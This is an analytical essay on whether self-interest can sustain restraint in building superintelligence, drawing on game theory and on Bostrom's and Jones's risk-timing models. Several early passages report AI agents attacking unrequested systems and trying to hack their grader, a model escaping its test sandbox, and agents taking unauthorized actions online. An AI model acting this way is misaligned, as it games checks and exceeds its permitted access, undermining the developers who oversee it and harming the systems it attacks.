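# Whether individual self-interest can sustain collective restraint in developing advanced AI

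## The claim that self-interest is enough

Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain. Nobody has built one yet, though several companies are trying. Many researchers fear that the attempt could end in a catastrophe, such as permanent loss of human control, that ruins or kills the developers along with everyone else. Some people argue that self-interest, even without altruism, would stop anyone who foresaw this outcome from working towards it. On this view, developers want to stay alive, healthy and rich, so once they understand the danger they should choose restraint, which means developing advanced AI more slowly than they could, or not at all.

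By December 2026 AI was doing a good part of the work of building AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, dated a drastic speed-up to roughly that summer and attributed it mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) described AI as surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain. Control of AI is lagging behind. In one incident that helped to change Amodei's mind about speed, a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

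### Yampolskiy's argument

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who coined the term "AI safety", made the case from self-interest in The Diary Of A CEO's *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett. He argues that the people building advanced AI have a lot to lose because they are often young and already rich, and their money would be no use to them if they died. If they understood the danger, he reasons, they would stop work on general superintelligence and instead sell narrow AI tools that each do one kind of job.

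A year later he applied the same argument to governments. In The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods*, an interview recorded on September 1, 2026, the host Nate Hagens suggested that any real stop would need the United States and China at one table. Yampolskiy agreed that this would be ideal, then gave rulers a more selfish reason to stop: "if they want to keep power, then they should not build superintelligence." He argued that neither the Communist Party of China nor President Trump would still be in charge of a world with something more capable than all humans combined. This argument may persuade even an elderly ruler who is not much moved by the loss of a few years of life but would hate to lose power.

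Both versions need the very strong premise that nobody can ever control a general superintelligence. Yampolskiy compares the task to building a perpetual motion machine, because the safety system would have to run forever without a single failure while the AI improved itself and dealt with hackers and malicious users. People often cite his estimate of a more than 99% chance of human extinction, but he told The Great Simplification that he uses the number only to express this impossibility and that the individual nines have no significance. If he is right, it makes no difference whether an American or a Chinese company builds a superintelligence first.

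Narrow tools matter to the argument because they suggest that companies could stop pursuing general AI without giving up much. Yampolskiy gives the example of training an advanced model only on protein folding and letting a human use it to cure diseases. "Pick one, monetize it, be rich and happy," he says of the diseases. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay in favour of much the same division between narrow and general AI, concedes that narrow AI was never the field's real goal and that many of the major companies openly say they are after general systems. Yampolskiy is asking those companies to give up that goal, and it is not clear that a protein-folding business would satisfy their investors.

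### What restraint could mean

"Stopping" covers several quite different policies, and the self-interested case for one may not carry over to another.

The smallest form of restraint is a pause by one firm. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment used for testing. Anthropic then halted some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) links that halt to agents under test that had taken unauthorized action on the internet. In November, Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*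 (Lotz, 2026).

Yampolskiy took the summer's pauses as a hopeful sign that builders may be realizing they would not personally benefit from something that kills everyone. That reads a lot into two pauses that both followed accidents. A company whose software has just broken out of a test has ordinary reasons to stop and investigate, including its reputation. The November delay is better evidence, since Amodei says no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. But he says the delay is meant to improve security and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) for the next model, which the company still plans to train.

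Pacing means letting AI capabilities advance no faster than the means of keeping them safe, and it works best if rivals do it together. Amodei, whose September essay was one of several calls in 2026 for a slowdown, says pacing does not mean halting training. His plan begins with outside evaluators inside each company, moves on to common limits among companies in democratic countries, and ends with coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. The rest of the plan needs other people's agreement, and some of it needs government support because of legal obstacles to coordination between companies.

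A moratorium is an agreed or legally imposed halt to a kind of AI development, either temporary or indefinite. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe two prominent proposals from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Its open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Its statement of October 2025 called for an indefinite prohibition on superintelligence, to be lifted only once there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support.

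Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence that leaves narrow AI alone. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that lawmakers in both the US and the UK had proposed bans by September 2026. The American bill, which Sanders and Casar summarize in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator has its rules in place. It defines superintelligence more broadly than usual, to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. A protein-folding model clearly falls outside this definition, but a good general-purpose assistant might not, so a company willing to give up superintelligence in the ordinary sense could still lose its main product under the bill.

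### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, gives reasons to doubt that if everyone prefers survival, everyone will act to survive. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of an online AI safety textbook, states that agents can each act rationally in their own interest and together produce an outcome that none of them wants.

The central idea is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends choosing between two coffee shops. Each prefers a different shop, but both care more about being together. If they are both at either shop, neither wants to leave alone for the other, so there are two equilibria. The theory identifies which outcomes are stable but does not predict which one will occur.

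Suppose there are two developers, A and B. Each can either restrain itself or race, which means developing AI as fast as it can. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are made up, and higher is better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race:

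| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 for doing the same and 4 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 for restraint and 2 for racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both showed restraint. A promise does not help unless something enforces it, because each would gain by breaking it.

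In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if and only if it expects restraint from the other:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by matching B. If B holds back, restraint is worth 4 to A and racing is worth 3; if B races, racing is worth 2 and restraint is worth 1. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will hold back, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is worth more when *p* is above one half. Different numbers would move the threshold, but there would still be one, and two developers who would both prefer to stop could still race because neither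 is confident enough that the other will hold back.

The tables differ only in whether racing against a restrained rival is better than joining that rival in restraint. The first table is more likely to apply when the winner's advantage (how much better it is to reach superintelligence first than to see a rival reach it safely) is large, and the second when fear of catastrophe is strong. Roussel and colleagues model two rival states and find that enough of this fear can make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does.

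Yampolskiy's own premise produces neither table. Suppose that superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, and that one racer is enough to create it. Then every cell except mutual restraint is worth 0 to both sides. If B holds back, A should obviously hold back too. If B races, A gets 0 for racing and 0 for restraint. Racing has lost all its appeal, and yet a mutual race is still an equilibrium, because neither side can save itself by stopping alone. (The tie is not quite exact, since a slower race might buy everyone a few more years.)

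Yampolskiy acknowledged on The Great Simplification that the labs' logic "makes sense theoretically", because a lab that stops by itself gets replaced while the others carry on, so "there is no benefit in them stopping." He concludes that everyone has to stop at the same time, under pressure from the US and China. This is a much more modest claim than the claim that rich young people would stop work if they understood the risks.

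### Olson and Parfit on shared interests

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a large group of self-interested people will not act on a shared interest unless something compels its members or rewards them separately for taking part. This contradicted the common assumption, later applied to AI, that a group will act on a shared interest much as a person acts on a private one. Trade unions were one of his main cases. When a union wins higher wages, everyone in the plant gets them, including workers who never paid dues. One worker's dues take a noticeable amount from that worker's budget but have no noticeable effect on the wage. So however much a worker wants the raise, that worker has a good reason to be a free rider, someone who enjoys a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it.

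Safety from a catastrophe is a benefit of this kind, because a company that keeps racing enjoys everyone else's caution as much as they do. Olson thought that small groups often manage better, because each member has a larger stake and the others notice who isn't contributing. This could apply to AI, since there are few companies at the frontier. He also thought that one member may care enough to pay for the whole benefit alone, as a big shipping company might pay for a lighthouse. But no company can prevent superintelligence through its own restraint, since another could still build it.

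Olson's remedy was to give each member a private reason to act in the shared interest. Sanders and Casar's bill would do this by threatening companies with a "corporate death penalty" and individuals with up to 20 years in prison. On Olson's account, one should expect people to need the threat of prison even to deter them from something that would kill them.

Self-interest, as a theory of rational choice, gives each person the aim that their own life go as well as possible. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, everyone achieves the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had followed it. Self-interest meets this definition in the prisoner's dilemma above, where two players who follow it perfectly get 2 each and two who ignore it get 3 each.

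Parfit did not think this refuted the self-interest theory. The theory is about what each person should do for themselves given what others do, and each player did that successfully. It does not claim that the result will be good for the group. I think the popular wording of the argument, "if they understood, they would stop," is misleading because it implies that a disastrous result means somebody failed to think clearly. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players reach that result even though they all think clearly.

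Parfit described two kinds of solution. A political solution changes the situation, for instance by penalizing the selfish choice. A psychological solution changes the people, who come to care about keeping promises, not free riding, or others. Only the political solution is compatible with the claim that self-interest is enough, but it requires somebody to impose the penalties. Yampolskiy in effect adopts this solution when he turns from the labs to the US and Chinese governments.

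### The links the argument needs

Self-interest can sustain restraint only if each person believes that restraint serves them. Amodei accepts Yampolskiy's inference but rejects his premise. He believes that it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." He also has reasons to continue that sound selfish, since he survived a cancer that medicine could not have treated fifty years ago and lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated that accepting a sizeable risk would increase many people's life expectancy.

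The people who decide must also share that interest and act on it. Yampolskiy himself gives a reason to doubt this. He says almost none of the very rich people he meets can tell him what another billion would do for them, and he likens their pursuit of it to an addiction. People who chase money they have no use for may not weigh their own welfare as his argument requires.

For self-interest to sustain restraint, holding back has to be each side's best response to what its rivals are doing or are likely to do. Rivals can want the same outcome without this being true, as the assurance game shows. Whether it is true depends on how much each side fears catastrophe, how much it fears losing, and what it can find out about its rivals.

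Finally, restraint has to last. An agreement that suits everyone when they sign it may stop suiting a company that has fallen behind or is running out of money, or a new government that disagrees with its predecessor. A permanent ban would have to survive every such change, but few are likely to happen during a six-week delay.

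## What one person gains or loses from advanced AI

Suppose someone who cares only about their own health, wealth and wellbeing could decide for the whole world whether and when to launch a superintelligence. This person would have no rivals to worry about. If even they would choose to launch quickly, the argument that self-interest can sustain restraint fails before competition is considered.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that people alive today would often gain from superintelligence despite its risks. Yampolskiy and others have compared building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today already faces death. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else now living is on course to die within decades. He prefers to compare superintelligence to risky surgery for a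 condition that will otherwise kill the patient. A patient with severe heart disease who refuses a bypass has a small chance of dying on any given day, but those chances add up.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching at all. He gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who faced that rate forever would live for another 1,400 years on average, since 1 divided by 0.0007 is roughly 1,400. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

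(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence did not affect ageing and added only 20 years of life, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest risk worth taking would still be 33%.

The general version uses hazard rates. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a death or disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet, and a person whose hazard rate of death stays at *m* has a life expectancy of 1/*m*. Let *m*₀ be the rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching immediately then gives the person more quality-adjusted years if

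*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the 97% threshold rises to 98.6% and the 33% threshold to 67%. If it is ten times as good, they rise to 99.7% and 93%.

The average hides how likely the person is to die immediately. A gamble with a 95% risk of death on the first day still gives 70 years of life on average, against 40 for doing nothing. The calculation also treats death as the worst possible outcome. If a failed launch led to something as bad as 1,400 good years are good, such as permanent enslavement, the highest acceptable risk would drop from 97% to about 49%. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building one could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

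### How long to wait

People can usually choose to delay advanced AI rather than launch it today or give it up forever. Waiting gives researchers time to make the launch safer, but some people will die before it happens. How long a selfish person should be willing to wait therefore depends on how much safer the delay makes the launch and how likely that person is to die in the meantime.

In a simplified case, a person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years. Launching today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and safety research cuts that risk by a fifth of its current level each year. If the benefits of a safe launch are large enough, the person will want only to maximise their chance of living to see one.

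| Years waited | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 16.0% | 97.5% | 81.9% |
| 2 | 12.8% | 95.1% | 82.9% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 92.7% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 90.4% | 83.0% |
| 6 | 5.2% | 85.9% | 81.4% |
| 8 | 3.4% | 81.7% | 78.9% |

The best choice is to wait three years and then launch with a risk of about 10%. In the third year, waiting removes 2.6 percentage points of launch risk, which just outweighs the 2.5% chance of dying first. In the fourth year, it removes only 2 points, while the chance of dying stays the same. By the eighth year, launching at the start would have been better.

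With calculus, if the risk falls continuously at a rate *r* and the person's hazard rate is *m*, they should launch when the risk reaches *m*/(*m* + *r*). For *m* = 0.025 and *r* = 0.2 this is 11%, which takes 2.9 years. (A fall of exactly a fifth over each year is a slightly faster rate, *r* = 0.223, and gives 10% after 3.1 years.)

Bostrom's own timing model maximises expected years of life, including the years lived while waiting. Under this model, the person should launch when the risk has dropped to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Using it lengthens the wait in the example above by less than two months. The table below shows this launch threshold for four rates of safety progress, and the waits Bostrom reports for three starting risks.

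| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(Bostrom's paper also prints 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95% and 1% progress. This looks like a slip, since his formula gives about 31.)

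When safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough. When it improves very slowly, waiting achieves so little that the person may as well launch, unless the risk is extreme. The longest waits are best when safety improves at a rate between these two. So a high risk is not enough to make a selfish person wait; waiting also has to reduce the risk. In Bostrom's model, never launching is best only when the risk is around 99% and safety research makes no progress at all. Yampolskiy thinks the world is more or less in this situation, so with his numbers the model supports his conclusion that advanced AI should never be launched.

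By these results, a permanent ban serves a selfish person only in those few cases. A prohibition that ends when the technology is safe enough could serve them in many more, although the Future of Life Institute's proposed condition of broad scientific consensus is probably much stricter than a 10% risk of extinction.

### Impatience and risk aversion

Most people would not launch a machine with an even chance of killing them, even if waiting made it only 1% safer each year. Launching is the best choice in the model because each of the 1,400 years of life counts in full, including those a thousand years away. Bostrom therefore tries discounting, which gives less weight to a year of life the further off it is.

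At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of life expectancy are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 are worth about 33. The highest risk worth accepting, if the only alternative is never launching, then falls from 97% to 44%. For someone facing a 50% risk that shrinks by 1% a year, discounting moves the best launch date from today to 29 years from now. Discounting matters much less when safety improves quickly. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years with or without discounting.

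Discounting can also make people hurry. If life after the launch will be much better than life now, an impatient person will want to launch sooner. If it will be twice as good, the threshold with 3% discounting goes back up to about 72%. But even an infinitely good future does not justify launching immediately at any risk. Someone who wants only to reach that future should still improve their odds of getting there, as in the worked example, which assumed such a future.

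Bostrom's third adjustment is for risk aversion. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining lifespan and tails kills them at once. He therefore raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical value from health economics, so that each extra year adds less than the one before. In the version with doubled quality of life, the threshold drops from 72% to about 61%, and waits generally become somewhat longer. This setting is not very cautious, since someone with these preferences would refuse to flip the coin for double their remaining life but would accept it for a little over two and a half times as much. People who would refuse that too, and there are probably many, should want more restraint than Bostrom's tables imply.

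### A short pause near the end

The models so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks a more realistic model would include a burst of progress after a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Until such a system exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Progress then slows again because they solve the easiest problems first.

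In Bostrom's scenarios, risk initially falls at a rate of 70% a year once the system exists, then at 25%, then at 5% or 10%, and in the long run at 2%. The timing formula shows why this leads to a short pause. Assuming 3% discounting, life twice as good after the launch, and no risk aversion, a person should keep waiting only while the risk is above a certain cutoff. That cutoff is about 3% in the first stage and about 12% in the second, then rises to 37% when progress slows to 5% a year and 53% when it slows to 2%. Someone who begins the pause at a 20% risk will therefore want to wait through the first stage but will probably see little reason to continue after progress slows. Bostrom finds that the best pause often lasts between a few months and a few years.

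Bostrom also models a person who does not know how dangerous the system is and learns from tests. Each test fails with a probability equal to the system's actual risk, so a very dangerous system fails repeatedly while a fairly safe one mostly passes. The best plan is then to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they don't, rather than set a launch date in advance. He says this helps only if the people in charge are willing to stop after a bad result.

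His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The first half counts against the argument from self-interest, because in many of his scenarios a selfish person should speed up development now, to reach the productive pause sooner, and save restraint for the last stage. This advice depends on being able to hold a finished system safely while researchers study it. The escape that led OpenAI to pause training in August 2026 suggests that the last stage before deployment could be one of the most dangerous. If so, some of the burst of safety progress would have to come before the system exists, which weakens the case for hurrying towards it.

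Bostrom himself says that his analysis does not imply any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do harm.

### What money alone would justify

Bostrom's results depend almost entirely on longer life. Yampolskiy's version of the argument is mostly about money, where the economics is much more favorable to restraint.

The economist Charles Jones studied the trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023). To compare money with survival, he uses the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay, or demand in pay, for a small change in their own risk of death, divided by the change in risk. For example, if workers want an extra $1,000 to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Jones uses about that figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which makes each year worth about $250,000. Average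 consumption was around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption.

How much risk someone should take to get richer then depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe this with a utility function, which gives a number for how well off a person is at each level of consumption. Here death has a utility of 0, and life at today's consumption (*c* = 1) has a utility of 6, to match Jones's estimate.

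With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption is worth the same amount. Utility is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption, so a tenfold rise in *c* from 1 takes utility from 6 to 8.3. The gamble is worthwhile if (1 − *x*) × 8.3 > 6, so the risk *x* must be below 28%.

With a curvature of 2, extra consumption loses value faster. Utility is 7 − 1/*c*, so a tenfold rise in consumption increases it only from 6 to 6.9, and the highest acceptable risk is 13%. Making the person infinitely rich would raise utility only to 7 and the acceptable risk to 14%, because consumption beyond the tenfold rise adds almost nothing to their well-being.

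The calibration slightly favors caution. In a later paper, Jones puts American consumption at $56,000, which would make a year of life worth about four and a half years' consumption and change the two thresholds to 34% and 17%. The change is noticeable, but the main point still holds that extra money eventually adds little to a person's well-being, and that this happens sooner for people who are already rich.

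Jones's fuller model lowers the thresholds further when curvature is 2 or more, because people would get richer even without advanced AI. Jones compares ordinary growth of 2% a year with growth of 10%, and with a "singularity" that makes consumption infinite at once. The table shows the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting in each case, and how that limit changes if AI also cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year.

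| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

In Jones's model, a person with a utility curvature of 3 should turn down infinite wealth if it comes with a 3% risk of extinction. But if AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, the same person should accept a risk of about 25%.

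Longer life changes the answer so much because, as Jones puts it, reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as extinction risk. A person with ten cars gains little from an eleventh, but an extra year of healthy life gives them another year to enjoy everything they have. This effect accounts for most of the last column. With Jones's discount rate of 1%, halving a 1% death rate raises the present value of a life with constant consumption by a third, which justifies a 25% risk of extinction even if no one gets richer.

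Jones also considers an AI that carries a risk of extinction for as long as people use it. In his model, continuing is worthwhile while growth divided by risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If AI gives 10% growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, the ratio is 10. A year of life is initially worth 6, so people should continue until they are rich enough to value it at 10. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, makes everyone 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, it takes four and a half years and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5 and people should stop at once in both cases. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% for illustration. Because this small change in risk cuts the answer under logarithmic utility from 40 years to zero, the model can't guide a decision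 without a reliable estimate of the risk, which nobody has.

Jones finds the results for logarithmic utility unappealing and says that a large economic literature focuses on curvature values above 1. If he is right, wealth gives a selfish person little reason to run a serious risk of extinction, and Yampolskiy is right that the money would be no compensation. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing has a much better reason to take that risk.

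Jones leaves out the option of waiting for AI to become safer, though he acknowledges that delay might be best. Houlden (2024) adds this option in an extension also titled *The AI Dilemma*. According to a correction from August 2025, a pause is optimal in some cases that the original results missed.

### What a selfish society would pay for safety

People can sacrifice for safety by spending money as well as by restraining AI development. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much income people who care nothing for future generations should give up to make it safer.

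He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of around 0.3%. In response, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP through lost economic activity. Many experts think the mortality risk from AI is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

How much people should spend depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In his baseline, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction over a decade and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He finds that a selfish society should then spend 15.8% of its GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. To allow for uncertainty, he also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged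 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs.

In a third of them, however, optimal spending was zero. This happens when the risk is tiny or when money does little to reduce it. Optimal spending would fall to zero if the baseline risk were 0.1%, or if the spending were five times less effective. As in Bostrom's timing model, people have no reason to make sacrifices over a danger they can't reduce.

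The result is a stronger argument for pacing than for a moratorium. A society that would rationally pay 8% of its income for safety should also accept somewhat slower growth from AI if the delay adds a similar amount of safety. But the result applies to a whole society acting as one person. An individual who gave up 8% of their own income would make almost no difference to their own chance of survival, and so has the same reason not to pay as Olson's union member.

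### Other ways to get the gains

The case for accepting a large risk depends on the claim that only superintelligence can save people now alive from ageing and disease. Yampolskiy favours narrow AI as an alternative, and ordinary medicine has also saved lives. The treatment that saved Amodei from cancer and the one that came too late for his father were both developed without superintelligence.

In the undiscounted launch-or-never model, these alternatives make little difference. If narrow AI and ordinary medicine could give a person 80 more years instead of 40, the threshold would fall only from 97% to 94%. Even 200 more years would leave it at 86%, because 200 is still small compared with 1,400. The alternatives matter far more to someone who discounts the future at 3% a year. The threshold then falls from 44% to 28% with 80 remaining years, and to 12% with 200. The value of the narrow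 route therefore depends heavily on how much a person cares about years in the distant future.

Better medicine also lowers the risk of dying while waiting. In the worked example, halving the yearly death rate to 1.25% lengthens the best wait from three years to about six and lowers the risk at launch to about 5%. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years, since most people could still expect to be alive by then.

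Bostrom does not say how likely such a breakthrough is. His main tables hold the death rate constant until launch, which in effect assumes it won't happen. His reasons include the time new treatments need to get through clinical trials and then reach billions of people. He also thinks a sudden change in the death rate just before superintelligence is more likely to be for the worse, for instance because of new bioweapons. These are decent reasons to expect little from medicine within five years, but weaker ones over thirty. An estimate of the chance of a breakthrough is most needed where the model recommends longer waits.

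Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, suggest preserving people who are about to die, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If preservation has a 50% chance of working, dying during the wait is only half as great a loss for a person, and the best wait in the worked example becomes a little over six years. With a 10% chance, it is only about three and a half years. Preservation does not protect anyone from a failed launch, so it strengthens only the case for waiting.

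Nobody knows how likely brain preservation is to work, since nobody has ever revived a preserved person. Bostrom has said there is some chance that existing methods already preserve enough for revival, but hardly anyone signs up for them. Someone who refuses preservation because they think it probably won't work can still reasonably fear dying before advanced AI is launched. It is harder to understand someone who would take a 50% risk of killing everyone for a longer life but hasn't looked into preserving their own brain.

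### What people want besides a long life

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the position he finds in Bostrom's paper abhorrent, although he counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI. One of his complaints is that Bostrom considers only people who already exist. This is striking because Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish longtermism, the view that decisions today should give heavy weight to the vast number of people who could live in the future. Häggström regards the paper's statement that it sets future generations aside as a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown the reckless policies readers are likely to take from it.

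This may be a fair objection to the paper's influence, but it does not affect the claim about self-interest, because a selfish person also disregards future generations. Bostrom replies that he never offered the calculation as his overall view. He has told critics that it might be one part of a more complicated ethics, which philosophers can best understand by working out one part at a time. He has also told them that governments in practice give far more weight to their living citizens than to people in the distant future. He has said that the 97% figure is the level of risk at which life expectancy stops rising, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be misleading.

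Häggström's second complaint, that Bostrom measures wellbeing and ignores what people want, does more damage to the self-interested case. He expects that an average person would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, let alone a 95% chance. One could reply that people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström calls this paternalism, and he opposes imposing a 95% risk of death on people for the chance of a very long life.

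He gives no survey to support his guess. But if he is roughly right, many people place little value on the centuries of extra life that drive Bostrom's results, and for them the relevant comparison may be closer to 60 years against 40 than to 1,400 against 40. Bostrom discusses a view of this kind, the "full cup", which holds that it is bad to die before about 70 but that living much longer does not make a person significantly better off. He concedes that this view would make the best date for superintelligence significantly later, but he rejects it because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month out of a year of life in return for excellent health. This shows that old people in poor health badly want to go on living, but no study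 of people alive today can settle whether anyone would value their 900th year as much as their 81st.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he finds a bit too far, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. The patient in Bostrom's analogy chooses their own operation, whereas the few people launching a superintelligence would be operating on everybody. A purely selfish person who gets to decide has no reason to mind this, so the objection is a reason not to leave the decision to self-interest.

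Bostrom argues that concern for family roughly cancels out as a reason to delay advanced AI. A grandmother may want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait for a safer one, but they may want an earlier launch for her sake.

The self-interested calculation also works for concern about people who are already alive, since each of them faces much the same trade-off between dying while waiting for advanced AI and dying because its launch fails. It does not work for someone who wants humanity to survive, because a failed launch would end the human race, while ordinary deaths during a delay do not threaten it. A purely selfish person would see no difference between a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certainty that a random 10% of people die, and both Bostrom's and Jones's models treat the two as equivalent. Most people would probably think the first was much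 worse, as Jones acknowledges.

Even a small amount of this concern can justify a good deal of restraint, because waiting a bit too long only slightly reduces a person's own chances. In the worked example, waiting six years instead of three lowers a person's chance of reaching a safe launch from 83.2% to 81.4%, but it cuts the risk that the launch kills everyone from 10.2% to 5.2%. Waiting ten years would cut that risk to about 2%, but would lower the person's own chance by roughly seven percentage points.

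## Whose interests differ and whose choices matter

The selfish person in these calculations is average, has 40 years left to live, and can decide for everybody. Nobody has that power, and few people are average. Almost everyone wants to be healthy and well off, but what they should want from AI depends on their age and circumstances.

### Age, health and wealth

Suppose superintelligence would add 20 healthy years to every life. The launch-or-never rule then implies that someone with *L* years left should accept any risk of immediate death below 20/(*L* + 20). An 80-year-old American, who can expect about 9 more years, should accept a risk of up to 69%. A typical 20-year-old, with 58 years left, should accept only up to 26%. If the real risk were 40%, launching would serve the older person's interests but not the younger person's.

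They also disagree about timing. The last column below applies the earlier worked example, with its 20% starting risk, to people with different numbers of years left.

| Years left | Highest risk worth taking for 20 more years | Best wait before launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | none |
| 9 | 69% | none |
| 40 | 33% | 3.1 years |
| 58 | 26% | 4.6 years |

The last row probably understates how patient young people can be, because it spreads their risk of dying evenly over their lives, when very little of that risk falls in the next few years. Someone whose risk stayed at 0.2% a year throughout the delay should wait 14 years.

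People agree more closely on whether to launch at all when a safe launch would benefit them more. If a safe launch gave everyone 1,400 years of life, the person with 9 years left should accept a risk of up to 99.4% and the person with 58 years left should accept up to 96%, though they would still disagree about when to launch.

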